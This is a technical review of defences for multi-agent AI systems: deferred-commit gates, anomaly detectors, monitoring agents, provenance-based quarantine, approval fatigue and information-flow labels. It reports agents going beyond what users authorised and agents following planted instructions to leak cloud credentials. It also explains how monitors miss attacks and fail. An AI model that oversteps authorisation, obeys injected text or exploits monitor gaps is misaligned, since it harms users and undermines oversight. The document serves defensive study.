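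Hempel and colleagues tested KAIROS on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as the agent. Attacks succeeded in 47.0% of cases without protection and 2.7% with KAIROS. When there was no attack, the agent completed 82.7% of its tasks without protection and 85.1% with KAIROS. With a strict version that refused every deferred effect, the attack success rate was about the same, but the agent completed only 42.7% of its tasks.

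That comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of waiting, because the strict version also lacked the second model. Some or all of the difference may come from using a model's judgement, regardless of when it is made. Hempel and colleagues also note that none of their benchmarks includes an attack built from steps that each look legitimate, which is where waiting should help most. The benchmarks use simulated tools, so an adapter stood in for the virtual machine's boundary. The hook example is a good argument for deciding at commit, but the advantage of doing so over a well-informed decision at proposal remains unmeasured.

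### Which effects can wait

Whether KAIROS can hold an effect depends on where the effect goes and whether the agent needs a reply.

| Effect | What KAIROS does |
|---|---|
| Writing or deleting a project file | Makes the change in a temporary copy |
| Sending a request that changes something, such as an email | Holds the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply |
| Fetching a web page | Decides before sending the request, because the agent needs the page |
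| Answering the user | Doesn't hold it |

A page request can leak data through its address, but the gate can't postpone the decision to allow or block it, so it has to use the information it has. A request that changes something can raise the same problem if the agent needs the real reply, such as the booking number for a new reservation.

Booking systems often allow cancellations, so an agent doesn't always have to wait before booking. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent make reversible bookings immediately but holds its confirmation email until the whole task is ready. If the agent has booked a hotel and the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the hotel and discards the email. In a test of irreversible emails, it released all 500 valid ones and none of the 500 invalid ones. This depends on somebody correctly classifying each tool's effects. The hotel still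 receives the booking before the task is complete, and a cancellation fee can remain after the system has undone everything else. *Cordon* (2026) also groups a task's actions, and holds outside effects until it has checked the whole task.

Holding several outside actions at a gate doesn't guarantee that all or none of them will happen. If a task ends with two emails, the first may go out and the second may fail. Mohammadi and colleagues report this as a partial commit for an operator to resolve, because software above the tools can't make separate outside services act as one. A payment can also be left incomplete when a shop reserves money on a customer's card and collects it later. If the owner approves the reservation but rejects the collection, the money stays reserved until somebody cancels the reservation.

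### What holding costs

KAIROS's checks are fast, adding about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each web request. Consulting the second model adds more overhead, raising token use by 17.7% in ordinary AgentDojo runs and 33.6% in runs with attacks.

Letting the agent continue with a stand-in reply has a larger drawback, because later steps may need something that hasn't actually happened yet. On AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, KAIROS reduced attack success from a published 37.8% to 1.7%, but the agent completed only 37.1% of its tasks under attack, compared with a published 55.5% for the unprotected agent. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their success rate, and those with two or more kept 62%.

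If KAIROS refuses a held effect, it can restore the files but can't erase the stand-in reply from the agent's context. It therefore sends the agent a notice of what didn't happen. An agent that ignores the notice may still tell the user that an email was sent.

The prototype can also keep only one group of effects open at a time. When another effect needs holding, or a request changes something outside, KAIROS has to decide on the waiting group. So if an agent sends several emails in a row, KAIROS has little time to gather evidence about each one.

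Long waits are also risky because the facts behind an action can change. An email drafted on Monday may quote the wrong price by the time the owner approves it on Friday. Atomix records what the agent read and cancels the waiting work if an earlier task changes that information before commit. It doesn't detect price changes made outside Atomix, so the gate should check the price again just before releasing the email.

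## What happens when the check is placed at the source, the hub or the sink?

A check at the source can stop a fault completely if it acts before another agent reads the faulty output, but it does little after that. A check at the sink still works later, but it also stops healthy work unless it has a record of which actions the fault has influenced. Cutting off a hub, an agent that exchanges messages with many others, can contain an attack even if the hub is healthy, but every agent that depends on the hub then loses its help. In most of the experiments behind these findings, the source is the agent whose output first goes wrong, which may be a step or two after the component where outside text enters.

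### Cutting off a suspicious agent

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a defence that acts on the source. The agents discuss a question in rounds. Each one answers, reads the answers of the agents linked to it, and answers again. After each round, G-Safeguard converts the messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A graph neural network then uses data from each agent and those linked to it to estimate how likely that agent is to be under attack. G-Safeguard removes the outgoing links of the agents it flags, so no other agent reads their messages in the next round.

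The tests used four network shapes. In a chain, each agent passes messages to the next. A tree branches out from one agent. In a star, a central agent exchanges messages with all the others, which aren't linked to each other. The fourth shape has random links. Some agents had instructions to spread wrong answers to common-sense questions. The table shows the share of agents that gave wrong or malicious answers, averaged over the five models tested.

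| Network | Initial round | Round 3, no defence | Round 3, G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 26% | 48% | 29% |
| Tree | 27% | 48% | 31% |
| Star | 28% | 55% | 30% |
| Random | 25% | 54% | 29% |

The fault spread furthest in the star and the random network. With DeepSeek-V3 in the star, the share of bad answers rose from 25% to 74%. G-Safeguard kept the averages within five points of their starting values, but it couldn't undo the damage from the first round. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker has already compromised some agents by the time G-Safeguard identifies it.

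The results were less consistent when the hostile text arrived through a tool. In the star network, G-Safeguard cut the share of bad answers from 40% to 4% with GPT-4o-mini, the model that had produced G-Safeguard's training data. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the share was higher with G-Safeguard in all four networks (25% versus 17% in the star). All five models date from 2024, so a team would need to repeat the test on its own models.

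G-Safeguard also needs training examples in which somebody has labelled the attackers. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, trained a detector on normal conversations only. They added random noise to the numbers for some of the messages, to imitate an agent that has gone wrong. BlindGuard then builds a summary *z*<sub>*i*</sub> for each agent from its own message, its neighbours' messages and the average of all messages. With *N* agents, the anomaly score of agent *i* is

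*s*(*i*) = −(1/*N*) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> sim(*z*<sub>*i*</sub>, *z*<sub>*j*</sub>)

where sim measures how similar two summaries are. The less an agent resembles the group, the higher its score, and BlindGuard cuts the links of the agents with the highest scores. On the same kind of attack, with GPT-4o-mini, the shares of bad answers after three rounds were as follows.

| Network | No defence | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard |
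|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 42% | 19% | 24% |
| Tree | 33% | 19% | 24% |
| Star | 50% | 19% | 22% |
| Random | 42% | 19% | 30% |

The star was the most dangerous network without a defence, but it was also the one BlindGuard protected best. Miao and colleagues explain that an attacker at the edge of a star can push its message to the centre, which sends it to every other agent. But a centre that disagrees with the rest of the group is easy to detect, and cutting its links protects most of the other agents at once. A chain spreads the fault one agent at a time, so cutting a link near the start protects every agent further along. In a random network, the fault can take another path if the detector misses one attacker early.

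The star wasn't always the worst shape. Attacks through tools did the most damage in the chain, while on two sets of general-knowledge and maths questions the damage was greatest in the random network. How far a fault spreads therefore depends on the kind of attack as well as the shape of the network.

These tests also made detection easier than it would be in practice, because every attacked network had exactly three attackers and BlindGuard always flagged three agents. Miao and colleagues tried a version that didn't use the number of attackers and instead flagged any agent whose score was above a fixed threshold. This version did about as well in the chain, but in the star the share of bad answers rose from 22% to 27%. When the attack came through the agents' memory, the share in the star rose from 9% to 16%.

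### A false alarm at the hub

In one test on a star network, the agents had to say where an aristocratic fox hunter might live. BlindGuard flagged the central agent, which was healthy, and missed one of the real attackers at the edge. The defence still worked because BlindGuard had cut the central agent's outgoing links. The missed attacker's answer reached the central agent but could not spread, since the agents at the edge could only reach one another through the centre.

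A hub can therefore be a good place to stop a fault even if the detector flags the wrong agent. But each agent in this test could answer a multiple-choice question alone, so the agents lost little when the discussion stopped. For the same reason, BlindGuard's small effect on accuracy when there was no attack isn't very reassuring. On one set of questions, accuracy was 88% to 90% with BlindGuard and 90% without it.

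The office assistant depends much more on its hub. Cutting the orchestrator's four outgoing arrows would leave the calendar agent without any tasks and stop every email the orchestrator sends. But it would leave open the route through the shared store, which has no equivalent in a star.

False alarms may also be more common in such a system. Miao and colleagues describe healthy agents that looked suspicious because they reasoned or formatted their answers differently from the group, and attackers that escaped detection by staying on topic and adding plausible caveats. In the office, the coding agent writes code while the calendar agent writes about meetings, so low similarity to the group is normal. G-Safeguard identified attackers with more than 80% accuracy when Wang and colleagues tested it on agents with different roles, but those agents were still answering the same kind of quiz questions.

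### A separate agent that listens

Both defences watch the whole discussion from outside. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) describes several positions for a dedicated monitoring agent. It can sit beside one agent and inspect what that agent sends and receives. It can act as a proxy that every message must pass through, which lets it block messages but may create a bottleneck. Or it can receive copies of all the messages, which gives it the widest view but leaves it unable to block them. A separate coordinator then decides whether to isolate the sender.

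Gosmar and Dahl compared these positions by reasoning about them, but tested only the listener. They gave it 500 synthetic attack messages and 500 harmless ones, many of which contained suspicious-looking phrases.

| Detector | Attacks caught (of 500) | Harmless messages flagged (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Four text-matching rules | 130 | 50 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 419 | 57 |
| Qwen3 8B | 217 | 11 |

The text-matching rules took well under a millisecond per message, while Gemma needed about 9.5 seconds on a laptop. That is too slow for a check that holds every message in a live conversation, but a listener can take that long because nobody waits for it. Letting two of the rules flag messages on their own avoided 89 calls to Gemma without changing its results. Much of Qwen's weakness came from the thresholds for its risk scores. After Gosmar and Dahl adjusted the thresholds on half of the messages,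 the share of attacks Qwen caught in the other half rose from 40% to 69%.

A listener's main advantage should be that it can recognise patterns across many messages. In a separate test, the prototype's check for such patterns caught 40 of 50 hostile conversations, but it also flagged all 25 harmless conversations in which somebody had a good reason to repeat a question. Gosmar and Dahl did not test attacks by several agents working together, which are the best argument for using a listener. They also measured only detection, not how far a message would have spread before the coordinator acted.

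### Tracing where the fault has gone

Zhan and colleagues designed Airlock for the period after an alert, when other agents may already have used the faulty output. It runs on EdgeCitadel, software that places a supervising program on each computer. Agents don't hold the credentials for devices or the messaging system, so their messages and actions must go through that program.

EdgeCitadel arranges tasks in a delegation tree. When a parent task creates a child task, the child's permissions must satisfy

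Scope(child) ⊆ Grant(child's agent) ∩ Scope(parent).

If the orchestrator's task may email only existing customers, a coding task it creates can't email anyone else, even if the coding agent is normally allowed to. But the tree records only which task created which. The research task and the coding task are on separate branches under the orchestrator, so a hostile note can still pass between them through the shared store.

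Airlock finds that connection in its provenance graph. When an alert flags a faulty output, Airlock traces forward to every task that has used it, directly or through other tasks. A child task becomes contaminated only if it receives faulty data, not through delegation alone.

Airlock can respond with a full quarantine or an optimized cut. Full quarantine pauses every contaminated task and holds its files and pending actions. The optimized cut searches for the least disruptive set of switches that separates the contaminated tasks from the protected sinks. A switch can temporarily hold a task, its outgoing actions or one queued event, or it can permanently revoke a permission. Airlock measures disruption by estimating how much healthy work each switch would stop.

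This is a minimum cut with a time limit. Let *R*(*a*) be the set of arrows that switch *a* removes, and *d*(*e*) the earliest time at which something could take effect through arrow *e*. Airlock counts only the arrows that the switch can remove in time:

*R̂*(*a*) = {*e* ∈ *R*(*a*) : *t*<sub>now</sub> + β + *L* < *d*(*e*)}

Here *L* is the estimated delay before the switch works, normally 400 milliseconds, and β is a planning allowance of 50 milliseconds. An email that will leave in two seconds therefore counts as stoppable, but one that will leave in 300 milliseconds doesn't, even if its switch has a low weight. Airlock then calculates the minimum cut using only the removals that can take effect in time.

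Zhan and colleagues tested the time limit by delaying the control messages by four seconds. The optimized cut let no harmful actions through in 12 runs, while a version that ignored deadlines let one through in 12 runs. The reasoning behind the time limit is sound, but a single failure is weak evidence of how much the limit helps.

### A temporary hold while the cut takes effect

Agents keep working while Airlock calculates and applies the cut, so a contaminated message could reach a new agent in the meantime. Airlock deals with this in three steps:

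1. It applies the first cut and labels every task on the contaminated side, so that any new action by those tasks has to wait. If a harmful action is due very soon, or the cut can't stop every harmful action in time, Airlock also puts a broad temporary hold on whatever the contaminated tasks could do next.
2. It waits for each computer to confirm its switches, then reads that computer's log up to the moment of confirmation. If a message got through just before the switch worked, Airlock now treats its recipient as contaminated too.
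3. It recalculates the cut and releases a temporary hold only if the remaining switches still block every route to the protected sinks.

Zhan and colleagues prove that no contaminated action reaches a protected sink once the second step has confirmed a complete cut. The proof assumes complete mediation and an alert that identifies the true origin. It doesn't cover actions between the alert and the confirmation. In the main tests, that interval had a median of 0.18 seconds and lasted at most 0.55 seconds in 90% of runs. The proof also depends on the labels. In a simplified simulation that labeled only the tasks already known to be contaminated, harmful actions got through after confirmation in 31 of 400 runs.

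### The smart-home comparison

The clearest comparison of these positions comes from a small smart-home service. A planner writes a device schedule once, at the start. An assistant reads the schedule, answers users' questions and, for about 30% of requests, controls a desk lamp. An automation agent controls two other devices every five seconds and never reads the schedule.

Zhan and colleagues put a false entry in the schedule and tried several responses. In some runs the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, and in others it came 15 seconds after the assistant had started work. The table gives averages over five runs, with the early alert first and the late alert second, and counts only what happened after the alert.

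| Response | Bad lamp commands | Answers based on the bad schedule | Correct answers | Healthy automation commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 / 13 | 45 / 33 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Reject the faulty schedule (source) | 0 / 13 | 0 / 33 | 45 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Cut the planner's outgoing links (source) | 17 / 11 | 45 / 33 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Stop the planner's team, including the assistant | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
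| Block all devices (sink) | 0 / 0 | 45 / 33 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Airlock, optimized cut | 0 / 0 | 35.6 / 32.6 | 9 / 0 | 13 / 10 |

Rejecting the schedule worked perfectly after the early alert but did nothing after the late one, because the false entry was already in the assistant's memory. G-Safeguard's response, cutting the planner's links, did little even after the early alert, probably because the planner had already delivered the schedule.

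Blocking every device stopped all the bad lamp commands at either time, but also stopped the automation agent, which had nothing to do with the fault. Both versions of Airlock stopped the lamp commands and kept the automation running.

Airlock was not the best response in every column, though. After the early alert, rejecting the schedule produced 45 correct answers per run, while Airlock averaged 9. All of Airlock's correct answers came from the one run in five where its hold arrived before the assistant's first read. After the late alert, full quarantine had the same results as stopping the team. The optimized cut kept the assistant available, but nearly all of the assistant's answers were wrong, because the test treated lamp commands as protected but not answers to users. An office that sends answers to customers would have to protect those as well.

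None of the responses to the late alert produced a correct answer. Blocking actions doesn't remove a false entry from an agent's memory, so the team also has to restore the memory to an earlier state.

### Why timing decides between source and sink

If *t*<sub>alert</sub> is the time of the alert and *L* the delay before a response takes effect, a check at the source prevents all the harm only if

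*t*<sub>alert</sub> + *L* < *t*<sub>first read</sub>

whereas a check at the sink has until the harmful action itself:

*t*<sub>alert</sub> + *L* < *t*<sub>action</sub>.

An agent has to read the faulty output before it can act on it, so there is always more time to intervene at the sink. Suppose the research agent saves false bank details in the shared store at 10:00, the coding agent reads them at 10:05, and an invoice goes out by email at 10:07. If the alert comes at 10:02, deleting the details is enough. At 10:06 the office has to stop the invoice, and at 10:08 it can only warn the customer. Deleting the details at 10:06 would still be worthwhile, because it would keep other agents from reading them later.

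In the smart-home runs with a late alert, 15 of the 81 tasks were contaminated and seven bad lamp commands had gone out before the alert. The next bad command came 7.6 seconds after it. That left plenty of time for Airlock, because 99% of its control messages took about 2.3 seconds or less, even at the busiest computer. But a detector also uses some of that time. A listener that takes 9.5 seconds to judge a message, as Gemma did on Gosmar and Dahl's laptop, could easily miss the chance to act at the source.

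### Does tracing help beyond one house?

The smart home has only three agents, and the fault stayed within one team. Zhan and colleagues also compared the responses on seven workflows with seven agents each, where a fault could cross from one team to another. A run counts as clean if no contaminated action reached a protected sink after the alert. The last column gives the median share of healthy work at risk that finished without a rerun.

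| Response | Clean runs (of 54) | Healthy work kept |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the faulty output | 3 | 100% |
| Cut the faulty agent's links | 12 | 100% |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 15 | 99% |
| Stop every task downstream in the plan | 54 | 38% |
| Block all protected sinks | 54 | 65% |
| Trace, and hold contaminated files and actions | 54 | 94% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 54 | 83% |
| Airlock, optimized cut | 54 | 100% |

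Stopping the team worked well in the smart home but failed in most of these runs, because other teams had already read the faulty output. Every response based on tracing contained the fault. The simple version, which holds contaminated files and actions without pausing any agent, preserved nearly as much work as the optimized cut. Zhan and colleagues had predicted that the cut would contain the fault in more runs than the simple version when contaminated agents were actively spreading it, but both contained it in every run. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from knowing where the fault went, and much less from optimizing the cut.

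A gate at the sink can use the same knowledge. In simulations, Zhan and colleagues tested one that held only the protected actions of contaminated tasks. It matched the optimized cut in 839 of 840 runs when the fault wasn't actively spreading. When contaminated agents kept taking undeclared actions and starting new tasks, its share of clean runs was about five percentage points lower than the optimized cut's, and it kept about six points less work. Also blocking everything those agents sent out almost closed the gap. The sink was therefore a good position, and blocking every device failed in the smart home only because that gate had no record of which commands the schedule had influenced.

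The optimized cut helped most when contamination spread heavily. In ten runs where contaminated agents started new tasks as often as the test allowed, the optimized cut kept all the healthy work, while full quarantine kept 54%.

Agent frameworks mostly let users stop either one agent or everything. In A2A, 12 of 42 runs were clean when only the faulty agent was cancelled. All 42 were clean when every task was cancelled, but none of the work at risk was kept. LangGraph can also return to a point before the fault and rerun the later steps. All 18 runs that used this method were clean, but only 16% of the work was kept without a rerun, and the reruns repeated 25 external actions.

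Most of these workflows ran fixed plans without a language model. In a separate test with real models and real lamps, agents prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby using a calendar that contained one false booking. The models accepted the false booking in every run. Without containment, they gave wrong lamp commands and posted wrong announcements after the alert, but either version of Airlock prevented both. When the false booking reached the agents through the main planner, full quarantine left all six user questions unanswered. The optimized cut let the assistant answer five of them correctly, because only one concerned the affected room.

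### Wrong alerts and slow logs

In nearly all these comparisons, the test software gave Airlock an alert that correctly identified the origin of the fault. A real detector may pick up only a later symptom. Zhan and colleagues tested this in 36 runs by reporting a contaminated output further downstream instead. Airlock can trace back to a cause, but in every run it ranked the symptom first and the true origin second. Starting from the symptom was enough in 27 runs, but failed in all nine runs of a workflow where a faulty plan had also reached other branches.

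If a detector wrongly blamed the orchestrator, as BlindGuard blamed the centre of the star, full quarantine would pause every task that had used the orchestrator's output. Zhan and colleagues did not measure how much work such mistakes would disrupt. EdgeCitadel's own detectors caught 35 of 36 faults, but these faults involved agents exceeding their permissions or time limits. An agent with permission to send email could send a false invoice without exceeding either.

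Tracing can also mark too much. In a trial where three coding assistants revised a document, one received an outdated version three times. Airlock marked 11 of the 22 entries on their shared message board as contaminated, because it counts everything an agent reads as used. It also kept the incident open when an agent read the outdated text to correct it.

Airlock's design assumes that agents don't adapt their behaviour to evade it. It covers an agent that follows a planted instruction, but not an attacker who studies the runtime to find an unrecorded channel. It also assumes that the central coordinator, the supervising programs and the gateways are trustworthy, so an attacker who took over the coordinator could release any hold. Nobody else has yet repeated the results. Zhan and colleagues ran all the comparisons on test systems they built, using their own versions of several competing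 defences, including G-Safeguard's response.

The coordinator also has to keep up with the logs. It kept up with about ten agents on three computers, but with 63 agents it fell behind by half a minute or more, and only 1 of 22 runs was clean. In those runs, Airlock never wrongly declared a fault contained or released a hold too early, but harmful actions went out before the coordinator had read the log entries that would have linked them to the fault.

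## What does it cost to send everything through a few gates?

Sending everything through a few gates produces false alarms, wears out the people who review them, and blocks some ordinary work because it shares a component with something sensitive. One broken gate can also stop the whole system. Each of these problems has a partial remedy, usually keeping routine actions away from the slowest or most error-prone check.

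### False alarms

Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its gate catches 95% of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. On an average day it flags 9.5 harmful calls and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flagged call in a hundred is harmful. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each flagged call needs more than eight hours to review a day's worth.

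Let *b* be the share of calls that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the gate catches, and *f* the share of harmless calls that it flags. The share of alarms that are real is then

*bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Here only 1 call in 10,000 is harmful (*b*), so a better catch rate hardly changes the share of alarms that are real. Catching every harmful call would add about one true alarm every two days. For half the alarms to be real, the gate could flag no more than about 1 in 10,500 harmless calls.

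Several gates in a row block more legitimate work than one gate does. If five gates each wrongly block 2% of harmless calls, and their errors are independent, a harmless call passes all five with probability 0.98<sup>5</sup>, so together they block 9.6% of legitimate calls. A harmful call also has to pass all five, so the company gets fewer misses but more false blocks. It can make the opposite trade by blocking a call only when two checks both flag it.

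Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, makes the opposite trade-off in its "auto mode", where a language model reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages of review. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. The second reasons at length, but only about the actions that the first flagged.

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
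|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. At these rates, the second stage would cut the false blocks on 100,000 harmless calls from 8,500 to 400. But it also lets through more of the actions the gate is meant to stop, and with only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

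Sending fewer calls to the gate also reduces false alarms. Auto mode lets read-only tools and edits inside the project folder skip the model. If 90,000 of the company's 100,000 calls were of this kind and none of them was harmful, the original gate would raise about 100 false alarms instead of 1,000 and still catch 9.5 harmful calls. This depends on choosing the exempt calls well, so auto mode suspends any user-written rule that it recognises as letting the agent run arbitrary code.

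Even with a 0.4% error rate, an agent that makes 200 checked calls has a 55% chance of at least one false block, if the errors are independent. Auto mode returns the refusal to the agent, which can try a safer method, so a false block usually leads to one retry. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, it hands the decision to a person. It also instructs the agent not to look for a way around the block, but can't enforce this through an instruction alone.

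### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked users to approve every file change, command and network connection. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), users approved roughly 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number of prompts grew.

Most requests are harmless, so even an attentive reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and a 93% approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness. An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) is better evidence of it. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

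The auto mode model blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It missed only six that a tester refused, so adding a tired reviewer behind it would have raised the total to 943, a gain of about half a percentage point. The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also published the study to justify a change to its own product. Even so, 13.6% is far too low to treat a stream of prompts as a reliable gate.

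People who get too many prompts also turn them off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, someone who approves `python3 setup.py` approves whatever that script contains. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research with the same lesson, that displaying a permission request doesn't ensure that the user understands it.

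Anthropic reduced the number of approval prompts by 84% with a sandbox. Inside it, the agent can read files and change those in its workspace without asking, but has no network access by default. The figure doesn't measure safety, though the sandbox also protects against mistakes that a person can't catch. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Since the employee had pasted in the instructions, they might well have approved the transfer if prompted. Blocking the connection, or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach, would have stopped the leak.

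These results suggest reserving human approval for actions that are rare, hard to undo and understandable from the prompt, when the reviewer has information that the software lacks. The office assistant might need its owner's approval to pay the first invoice with new bank details, which the owner can check by phoning the supplier, but not to send each reply about a meeting. It may also be better to request approval for a whole plan than for each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they review, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but they show that people are reading the plans. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

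A reviewer also needs the expertise to judge the request. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine because a typical user can't be expected to understand a shell command. For such users, a fixed boundary is safer than asking them to approve commands they can't evaluate.

### Labels and label creep

With information-flow control, each piece of data carries a label that a gate can check, like the "tainted" and "secret" labels in FORGE. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary access control, which only allows or denies an agent access to a resource.

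Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe the standard rule. If an agent derives *z* from *x* and *y*, then *z* gets the combined label

ℓ<sub>*z*</sub> = ℓ<sub>*x*</sub> ⊔ ℓ<sub>*y*</sub>,

where ⊔, called the join, gives the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. Trusted and untrusted data combine to give untrusted data, and public and secret data combine to give secret data. A label can also list the people who may read something. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, then only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

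Under this rule, labels can only become stricter. Suppose the office assistant's calendar agent reads a confidential medical appointment and reports it to the orchestrator. Everything in the orchestrator's context now counts as secret. If the orchestrator then asks the coding agent to email a customer about a software bug, the request is labeled "secret" even though the email has nothing to do with the appointment. A gate at the tool proxy that keeps secrets inside the office has to refuse the email or ask a person. Security researchers call this build-up label creep, and an orchestrator is especially prone to it because unrelated tasks share its context.

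### A simulation of label creep

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026) simulated how much the arrangement of agents affects this problem. The main comparison used five agents with tools and 1,000 randomly generated tasks. Each task had 20 tool calls, some of which needed the results of others. The researchers marked some calls as sources of sensitive data. Any agent that received sensitive data, even just to pass it on, was labeled sensitive for the rest of the task.

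The study measured utility loss as the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or ran in an agent already marked sensitive. Some loss is unavoidable: if four of 20 calls introduce sensitive data, the loss is at least 20% in any network. The study therefore compared each network with an ideal one, which linked two agents only if the task required one to use the other's result. The excess loss is the difference between the two networks' utility losses.

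| Network | Excess loss with four sensitive calls | Links with 5 tool agents | Links with 20 tool agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | About 5 percentage points | 5 | 20 |
| Hierarchy | About 4 points | Not given | Not given |
| Ring | About 3 points | 5 | 20 |
| Mesh (every pair linked) | About 0 | 10 | 190 |

The shapes of the star, ring and mesh determine how many links each has. In a 20-call task, five percentage points is one extra call, so the star's penalty is modest. It arises because the hub picks up labels from the results it passes between agents, then spreads those labels when it relays something else. In a mesh, the two agents communicate directly, so the others don't pick up the labels.

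Across nine networks, including five random ones, those with a higher density (the share of possible links that exist) tended to lose less utility, with a correlation as strong as −0.96. Networks with longer average paths tended to lose more, with a correlation of 0.87 when ten calls were sensitive. Nine networks is a small sample, and density and path length overlap as measures because adding links shortens paths.

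More agents also reduced the loss, because each agent's separate context kept some labels contained. But the operator then had more links to monitor, and in a mesh the number of links grows with the square of the number of agents. Gregory and colleagues suggest a sparse random network as a compromise. They say it has 70% fewer links than a mesh, but the five-agent network behind this suggestion had seven of the ten possible links, which is only 30% fewer. A 70% reduction would leave three links, too few to connect five agents.

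Grouping the sensitive tools in particular agents lowered the loss in every network without adding any links. An office could, for example, give one agent all the tools that read payroll and bank records. The excess loss relative to the ideal network rose, however, because grouping lowered the ideal network's loss even more than the others'.

The simulation always sent data along the shortest path and used no live agents or language models. Real agents often take longer routes, which would expose more contexts to a label, so the star and the ring might do worse in practice than in the simulation. The measure counts every call in a sensitive context as a loss, but a real gate would still allow many of them. Gregory and colleagues haven't yet tested whether the same differences appear in real workloads. Each direct link that avoids mixing at the hub also bypasses any gate there.

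### Reducing label creep

No network avoids the loss entirely, so some data has to lose its label or never receive one. In FIDES, an earlier system from Microsoft, untrusted text stays in a named variable that the planning model can pass to tools without reading. The plan remains trusted unless the model opens the variable. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia on FIDES. Prudentia shows the model which actions its labels will block, so that the model can plan around them.

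Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse a piece of data, which changes its label from untrusted to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs that each need a trusted context, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. In tests on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent without labels, which asked about every consequential action, needed 48.2 approvals on average across the tasks it completed. Basic labels lowered this to 32.4 and FIDES to 18.8, and Prudentia needed up to 2.9 times fewer approvals than the agent without labels.

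Those counts assume that the reviewer always decides correctly, since no people took part. Endorsement also makes a single decision matter more, because a user who endorses an email without noticing a hidden line makes that line trusted too. One careful reading is probably still better than ten hurried approvals, given how quickly Anthropic's testers stopped noticing dangerous commands. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer an equivalent for secrets, because whether someone may release private information depends on the situation.

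More precise labels can help too. The standard rule assumes that a model's output depends on everything in its context. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates which inputs the model used, based on how strongly its attention connects the output to each one. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model moves information between positions in a text. A model can attend to an input without using it, so Sightline learns the difference from labelled examples.

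In a replay of 120 steps in which an agent under attack had called tools, Sightline removed 50% of the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9% of the real influences, on average across task runs. All 34 calls that carried out an attack kept an untrusted label, so a strict gate would have blocked them. In separate timing tests, the analysis took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per model call.

With the standard rule, a label is never missing if the system records every input. Sightline instead limits the average share of missed influences, and only if new calls resemble the ones used to set its threshold. An attacker can write text that resembles none of them. Xu and colleagues also prove that an input can decide the output even when attention to it is weak. More precise labels are therefore useful for reducing unnecessary approvals, but relying on them to release a large payment automatically is risky.

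### When the gate breaks

When everything passes through one gate, a failure there can stop the whole system. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, which delivers and filters traffic for many websites, had a major outage that was not caused by an attack. Cloudflare (2025) traced it to a change in database permissions, which put duplicate entries into a file used by its check for automated visitors and doubled the file's size. The network had trouble delivering traffic for about two hours and ten minutes, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025). A second failure on 5 December affected 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes.

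When a gate stops working, it can fail open, which lets actions through unchecked, or fail closed, which blocks them. At 100,000 calls a day, an outage of two hours and ten minutes affects about 9,000 calls. If 10 of the day's calls are harmful and arrive at random times, failing open lets through about one of them, while failing closed blocks about 9,000 harmless ones. These numbers favor failing open, but they don't apply when an attacker can crash the gate, because the attacker will send the harmful call while it is down.

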